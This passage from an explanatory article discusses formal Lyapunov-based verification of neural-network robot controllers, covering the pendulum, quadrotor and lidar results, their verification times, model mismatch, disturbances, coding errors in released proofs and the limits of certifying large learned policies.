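Another term penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Smaller weights tend to make the networks' outputs change more gradually with the state, which tightens the linear bounds and makes the final check easier. Training also starts on a small B and enlarges it in stages, as the 2021 method did for the pendulum.

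Wu and colleagues had already shown that training improves when a gradient search finds most counterexamples and a MIP solver is called only periodically. On the pendulum, this approach took about 8 seconds on average and succeeded in every run, while training with only the MIP solver took more than 300 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs. Yang and colleagues left the verifier out of training entirely.

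This does not weaken the proof, because the final check covers every state in B, apart from the tiny box around the goal, and does not depend on how the networks were trained. If the search missed a counterexample inside the region to be certified, the check cannot succeed, and the engineer has to lower ρ or train again. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, reran the released training code and found that it took 7 to 12 minutes per system. The final check takes less time than that for the smaller systems, but 1.1 and 8.9 hours for the two quadrotors.

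### Adding the observer

In output feedback, the controller receives a sensor reading y_t = h(x_t) instead of the state. The observer keeps an estimate x̂_t and updates it at every step:

x̂_{t+1} = f(x̂_t, u_t) + φ_obs(x̂_t, y_t − h(x̂_t)) − φ_obs(x̂_t, 0).

The first term uses the robot model to predict the next state. The other two terms form a learned correction that depends on the difference between the actual reading and the reading expected from the estimate. If the estimate is right, this difference is zero, the two terms cancel, and the next estimate is also right. The classical Luenberger observer has the same structure, with a fixed matrix in place of the network φ_obs.

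The controller network takes both the state estimate x̂_t and the raw sensor reading y_t as inputs. For linear systems the best controller needs only the estimate, but in a nonlinear system the same estimate can correspond to different true states, and the reading helps the controller tell them apart.

The proof must account for both the true state x_t and its estimate x̂_t, because the true state determines the readings and the motion, while the estimate affects the command. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the Lyapunov conditions to the pair (x_t, e_t), where e_t = x̂_t − x_t is the estimation error. For a robot with n state variables, the Lyapunov function V depends on 2n variables and is zero only when the robot is at its goal and the estimate is exact. A successful check proves that the distance to the goal and the estimation error both go to zero from every combination of initial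 state and error in the certified region, assuming a noise-free sensor and an exact model.

The training loss for these systems includes the observer's error in predicting the next state. Without this term, training easily diverged.

### Results

Yang and colleagues certified controllers for five systems. In path tracking, a vehicle steers along a circular path, and its state is its distance from the path and its heading error. All the networks use leaky ReLUs.

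| System | State variables in the proof | Hidden units: controller | Hidden units: observer | V (hidden units) | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state | 2 | 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 | none | network (16 + 16 + 8) | 33 seconds |
| Path tracking, full state | 2 | 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 | none | network (16 + 16 + 8) | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 8 + 8 + 8 | 8 + 8 | quadratic | 94 seconds |
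| 2D quadrotor, full state | 6 | 8 + 8 | none | quadratic | 1.1 hours |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8 + 8 | 8 + 8 | quadratic | 8.9 hours |

These times appear to be for one check at a fixed ρ, without the bisection. Yang and colleagues' code page includes a log of such a check for the angle-only pendulum, with running times that total about 96 seconds.

The angle-only pendulum must balance upright with a motor torque of at most mgl/3, where mgl is the torque that gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. Beyond about 19 degrees from upright, the motor is weaker than gravity, and a pendulum at rest there will fall. Earlier work on neural Lyapunov functions had allowed a torque of up to 8.15mgl, even when the full state was known. The box B covers angles up to 72 degrees from upright and errors of up to 18 degrees in the estimated angle.

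The lidar quadrotor must fly at a constant height of one metre. Its state consists of height, tilt and their rates of change, since horizontal position does not matter. The lidar measures distances of up to 5 metres along six rays, though Shi and colleagues, who follow the released code, list four rays. B is rather small. The height can be off by 10 centimetres and the tilt by 36 degrees, with estimation errors of up to 5 centimetres and 18 degrees. In one simulation, the quadrotor recovered even though its height estimate started half a metre off, but the proof does not cover this case.

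The two quadrotors provide the clearest evidence for the new condition. When Yang and colleagues trained controllers for them with the old condition, which requires V to fall on all of B, the gradient search kept finding counterexamples, so no controller was worth verifying. With the new condition, the search quickly stopped finding counterexamples for the lidar quadrotor during training.

V is quadratic for all three of the hardest systems. Yang and colleagues say that quadratic functions are often easier to train and interpret, although networks can represent more shapes. The lidar quadrotor's controller and observer have 32 hidden units in total, compared with 24 in the controller alone for the 3D quadrotor of 2021. The main advance was therefore in the equations and sensors that the proof could include, much more than in the size of the networks.

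Yang and colleagues also compared α,β-CROWN with the MIP verifier of Wu and colleagues, which handles nonlinear equations by dividing the box into pieces and putting linear bounds on the equations in each. Both tools checked the same networks, trained with Wu and colleagues' method. For the cart-pole, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and the MIP verifier 448. For PVTOL, a planar aircraft with six state variables, the times were 217 and 1,935 seconds. Both tools omitted the same states in the PVTOL check because of a coding error in the original. On the two smallest systems, the times differed by less than four seconds. α,β-CROWN took 11.7 seconds for path tracking and the MIP verifier 13.3. For the pendulum, α,β-CROWN took 11.3 seconds, most of it start-up, and the MIP verifier 7.8.

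Part of the speed-up may come from hardware, because α,β-CROWN runs on a graphics processor and Wu and colleagues ran their MIP solver on ordinary processors. Hardware does not explain the larger certified regions. For the pendulum and path tracking, the new condition certified more states than the old one with the same networks.

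## How large a system can be certified, and what does the proof say about a real robot?

The 2024 proof for the lidar quadrotor covers eight state variables and took 8.9 hours to check. Shi and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that proof, blame the training method for much of this time. Counterexample-guided training removes violations at individual states, but the verifier must bound the violation over whole boxes of states. Those bounds can be loose even when no state in the box violates the condition. For example, the one-dimensional controller meets the condition everywhere on [0, 4] with ρ = 3.3, but the verifier needs seven boxes to prove it.

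### Training on the verifier's bounds

Shi and colleagues therefore train the networks to have tight bounds. They train on boxes that together cover B. For each box, linear bound propagation gives an upper bound on the violation, and gradient descent adjusts the controller and V to reduce that bound. After each pass through the data, the algorithm halves every box whose bound is still above zero, in the direction that gives the lowest training loss. The verifier later starts from these boxes instead of from B. For the lidar quadrotor, training began with 44,032 boxes and ended with 20 million. By then 94% of them passed, so the verifier only had to split the rest.

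| System | State variables in the proof | Verification time, 2024 method | Verification time, Shi and colleagues | Boxes visited | Share of B certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state | 2 | 33 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 12 | 88% |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 134,187 | 52% |
| 2D quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 154 million | 1% |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.7 billion | 0.1% |

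The last column divides the certified volume that Shi and colleagues report by the volume of B. The box counts appear to leave out the boxes inherited from training. Those boxes matter a lot, because without them the verifier had not finished checking the lidar quadrotor after 12 hours.

Training on bounds is slower, taking 2 hours for the lidar quadrotor compared with 7.5 minutes for the 2024 method, but the total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8. For the full-state quadrotor, the total time rose from 1.2 hours to 1.5, but the certified region was 16 times larger.

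The lidar quadrotor's certified region grew 164-fold in volume, from 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ in 2024 to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ in the newer result, in units that mix metres, radians and their rates of change. Volumes in eight dimensions are hard to picture, but these can be compared with the volume of B, which is about 0.001. The 2024 region fills about 1/150,000 of B, and the newer one fills about 1/900.

A box with the same volume as the 2024 region would be 23% as wide as B in each direction. It would allow the quadrotor to start about 2 centimetres from its target height and tilted by 8 degrees, with errors of 1 centimetre and 4 degrees in the estimates. The equivalent box for the newer region is 43% as wide as B, so each of these numbers roughly doubles. The real regions are not boxes, and extend further in some directions than in others.

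The number of boxes visited is a better guide to how large a system the method can handle. If the 2.7 billion boxes formed a regular grid, it would have about 15 divisions along each of the eight dimensions. The same grid in 12 dimensions, enough for a full 3D quadrotor with a known state, would have about 10¹⁴ boxes. Checking them at the speed of the lidar check, close to a million boxes per second, would take nearly five years. This estimate is crude, because the verifier splits some parts of B much more finely than others and better training can reduce the number of splits. Shi and colleagues say that there may be "fundamental challenges" when a system has too many dimensions, and suggest branching on units inside the networks as well as on the state.

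### Continuous time and other recent attempts

All of these proofs are in discrete time. The robot model jumps from one state to the next every 0.01 or 0.05 seconds, and the proofs do not cover the moments in between. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) removed this gap in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* by working in continuous time, where V̇ must be negative.

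Their training uses a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that is zero at the goal and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. The first stage trains V to resemble this function, and enlarges the box whenever a converging simulated trajectory passes outside it. The second stage removes counterexamples. For the cart-pole, the certified region was about 330 times larger than the one from Shi and colleagues' method.

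The verification is harder, though, because V̇ is the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity of the state, and linear bounds on products are loose. α,β-CROWN took less than 4 seconds for each system with two state variables, while dReal, a general-purpose solver that earlier work had relied on, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. α,β-CROWN took 21 hours for the cart-pole, which has four state variables.

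For the six-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved only that the state cannot leave a certain set. The proof took 58 hours and checked a thin shell where V is between 0.2 and 0.2 + 10⁻⁵. They also report a region for this quadrotor 150,000 times larger than the previous best. A gradient search found no counterexamples in that region, but they have no proof of convergence there. For the 12-variable 3D quadrotor, the search often found counterexamples, so the evidence is a simulation of more than a million trajectories, all of which converged.

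Other work from 2026 has stayed at or below eight variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tests a ring of coupled units, each with one state variable. The share of the box that is provably invariant falls from 87% with two units to 0.85% with eight. Some of this drop is due to geometry, since the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions and 1.6% in eight. An LQR baseline did worse at every size, with 0.55% at eight units.

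*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) extends the mixed-integer approach to quadratic functions and enlarges the certified region without retraining the networks. It leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller that levitates an iron ball, a system with three state variables.

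Tedrake's group has not certified a neural-network controller for a system with more than 12 state variables, the number in its 2021 quadrotor. The quadrotor proof was for a small network fitted to the equations of motion.

Dai and colleagues' method cannot certify controllers for some robots, even when the system is small. They point out that no controller whose commands vary continuously with the state can stabilise a unicycle, and all their networks are of this kind.

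### When the model is wrong

A Lyapunov proof applies to the function f that predicts the robot's next state. Shi and colleagues assume that f is known, and Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty only in the robot's initial state and the initial estimate of that state. If the real robot behaves differently from f, it can diverge even if it starts in a certified state.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose that without control the state grows by 35% per step in the real system but by 20% in the model. The state x = 3.2 is inside the certified region, which extends to 10/3. The motor pushes back with its full force of 1, but the next state is 1.35 × 3.2 − 1 = 3.32, and after ten steps x is about 9.8. The real system's region of attraction ends at 2.86, so the states in one-seventh of the certified region diverge.

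The decrease rate κ provides some protection against modelling errors. With κ = 0.1, the certified region remains valid for any growth factor up to 1.3, because V falls by at least 10% per step in the model and an error of 0.1x can at most use up that margin. With κ = 0.01, the region extends further, to 4.76, but is valid only up to a growth factor of 1.21. Choosing κ to get the largest region therefore leaves the least room for such errors.

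This kind of mismatch is why V sometimes rose in the 2021 simulations of the 3D quadrotor. The fitted network had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for the other systems. The quadrotor still reached its goal every time.

Dai and colleagues reply that LQR is useful even though its Lyapunov function can also rise under the full equations. This is a reasonable defence of the controller, but once V can rise, the certificate no longer proves that the state must reach the goal, and the evidence for convergence comes from the simulations.

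The 2024 method closed this gap by checking the equations directly. But the equations are also a model, with assumed values for mass, motor strength and air resistance, which is often set to zero. Fitted networks are also still in use. In the Lyapunov benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a shallow ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations so that verifiers without support for sines and cosines can run the benchmark.

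### Adding disturbances to the proof

One remedy is to include the errors in the proof. Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial on α,β-CROWN gives a condition for a system with a disturbance w_t, such as a gust of wind:

V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x_t) + ψ(w_t).

Here ψ measures how much a disturbance can raise V, and ν is the largest value it can take. If ν is at most κρ, the state can never leave the certified region. Starting from V ≤ ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ, which is ρ again. The verifier must check this for every combination of state and disturbance, so each component of the disturbance adds a dimension to the search. (The next state must also remain in B, as before.)

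In the one-dimensional example, with ψ(w) = |w|, a state in the region up to 10/3 stays there under any push of up to 1/3 per step. For the region up to 4.76, with κ = 0.01, the limit is only 0.048. The error in the growth factor acts like a push of 0.15x, which is 0.48 at x = 3.2 and exceeds both limits.

The proof's conclusion is also weaker. Under a constant push of 1/3, the system comes to rest at x = 2/3 instead of at the goal, and the theorem guarantees only that it stays in the region. That is probably the strongest guarantee one could reasonably expect for a drone in wind. An engineer still has to choose ν, and the proof doesn't cover gusts stronger than that. When the real Acrobot left its verified funnel, Majumdar and colleagues likewise blamed errors that the proof didn't cover.

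### Tolerances and coding errors

Numerical tolerance is a much smaller problem. The tutorial's example allows the decrease condition to be violated by up to 10⁻⁶, with κ = 0.1. This has the same effect as a disturbance with ν = 10⁻⁶, so V still falls to about 10⁻⁵ or lower, and the robot ends up extremely near the goal.

Some checks skip a tiny box around the goal, but a system could in principle enter that box and leave it again. Li and colleagues (2025) instead skip a set where V is below a small threshold, and they prove that the state enters this set in finite time and stays there.

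Coding errors can do far more damage. In Wu and colleagues' PVTOL check, the code was meant to skip only a small box around the goal, where all six state variables are below 0.1 in size. Yang and colleagues found that it skipped every state where *any* of the six was below 0.1. The intended box is a millionth of B, but the code skipped 47% of B, including every state in which the aircraft is level. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training on this system no longer succeeded. Shi and colleagues have since trained and verified a controller for it.

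Li and colleagues (2025) report a different mistake in two earlier continuous-time methods. At the goal, the controllers did not output the command that would hold the system there, so the goal was not an equilibrium and the convergence guarantee was unsound.

A verifier cannot detect mistakes like these, because it checks only the problem as coded. Other researchers found the PVTOL error by reading and rerunning released code. The MIP solver also could not have exposed the gap in the 2021 argument for the certified region, because that gap was an error in the mathematics.

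### Reaching the goal and avoiding harm

A stable robot can still hit something on the way to its goal. A stability proof gives some protection, because the state never leaves the certified region. The lidar quadrotor's region keeps it within 10 centimetres of its target height, so in the model it cannot crash into the ground. But the full-state quadrotor's box extends 75 centimetres from the hovering point in each direction, so the stability proof alone does not rule out a collision with a wall 50 centimetres away.

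A barrier function h addresses this directly. It is a function of the state that is zero or positive in a safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, the tutorial's condition is that the rate of change of h is at least −αh everywhere in the safe set, for some positive constant α. This allows h to decrease, but its maximum rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h does, so a state that starts in the safe set stays there.

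α,β-CROWN can check this with the same kind of "or" as the Lyapunov condition: at each state in a box, either h is negative or the limit holds. The tutorial also covers the case where no controller has been chosen. For many robots the motion depends linearly on the command, so the best command is always at a corner of the allowed set. With two rotors, that means checking four commands at each state.

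Dai and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they could readily extend their method to barrier functions. A robot that never moves may satisfy a barrier function, so satisfying one isn't enough to make a robot useful. A barrier function also depends on the model as much as V does. Someone has to specify the unsafe states too, which is easy for a wall at a known position but much harder for a person walking through a kitchen.

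### Policies that nobody can model

Tedrake and Dai also coauthored *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), which tests policies for a very different kind of robot. Toyota Research Institute's *Large Behavior Models* describes such policies, which "directly command robot motions", and illustrates them with a robot closing a bag of fruit. According to The Robot Report, Tedrake's new company focuses on deploying these models.

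Network size is only part of the reason these policies lack Lyapunov proofs. Verification benchmarks already include very large image classifiers, although those checks cover only small changes to single images. A Lyapunov proof also requires a model and a goal state. According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, learned policies have succeeded at "hard-to-model tasks". A closed bag of fruit, for example, can have countless shapes, so there is no single goal state, and nobody has equations that predict how the bag will fold. If the policy relies on cameras, the proof must also cover how every scene produces an image. Yang and colleagues would like to handle images and point clouds in future work.

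Statistical testing on the real robot avoids all of this. If n independent trials all succeed, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 successes put it below 1%. The million simulated trajectories of the 3D quadrotor put the failure rate in that simulator below about 3 in a million. Such a bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A robot can fail much more often in a new kitchen, or when a person deliberately looks for a weakness.

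Testing and proof also catch different mistakes. In the one-dimensional example with the wrong growth factor, a seventh of the certified states diverge on the real system, so 20 trials from random certified states would have a 95% chance of including at least one divergence. No check of the model could find this error. But if only one state in a million diverged, 20 trials would almost certainly miss it, while a verifier with a correct model would catch it.

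Tedrake said in 2026 that the practical success of machine learning is far ahead of theoretical understanding. The Toyota Research Institute also works on detecting failures of learned policies while the robot is running. Its *Trustworthy Learning Under Uncertainty* lists a 2025 paper on doing this without training on examples of failure. Such a detector needs no equations for the bag, but it can only help if it detects the failure while there is still time to stop the robot.
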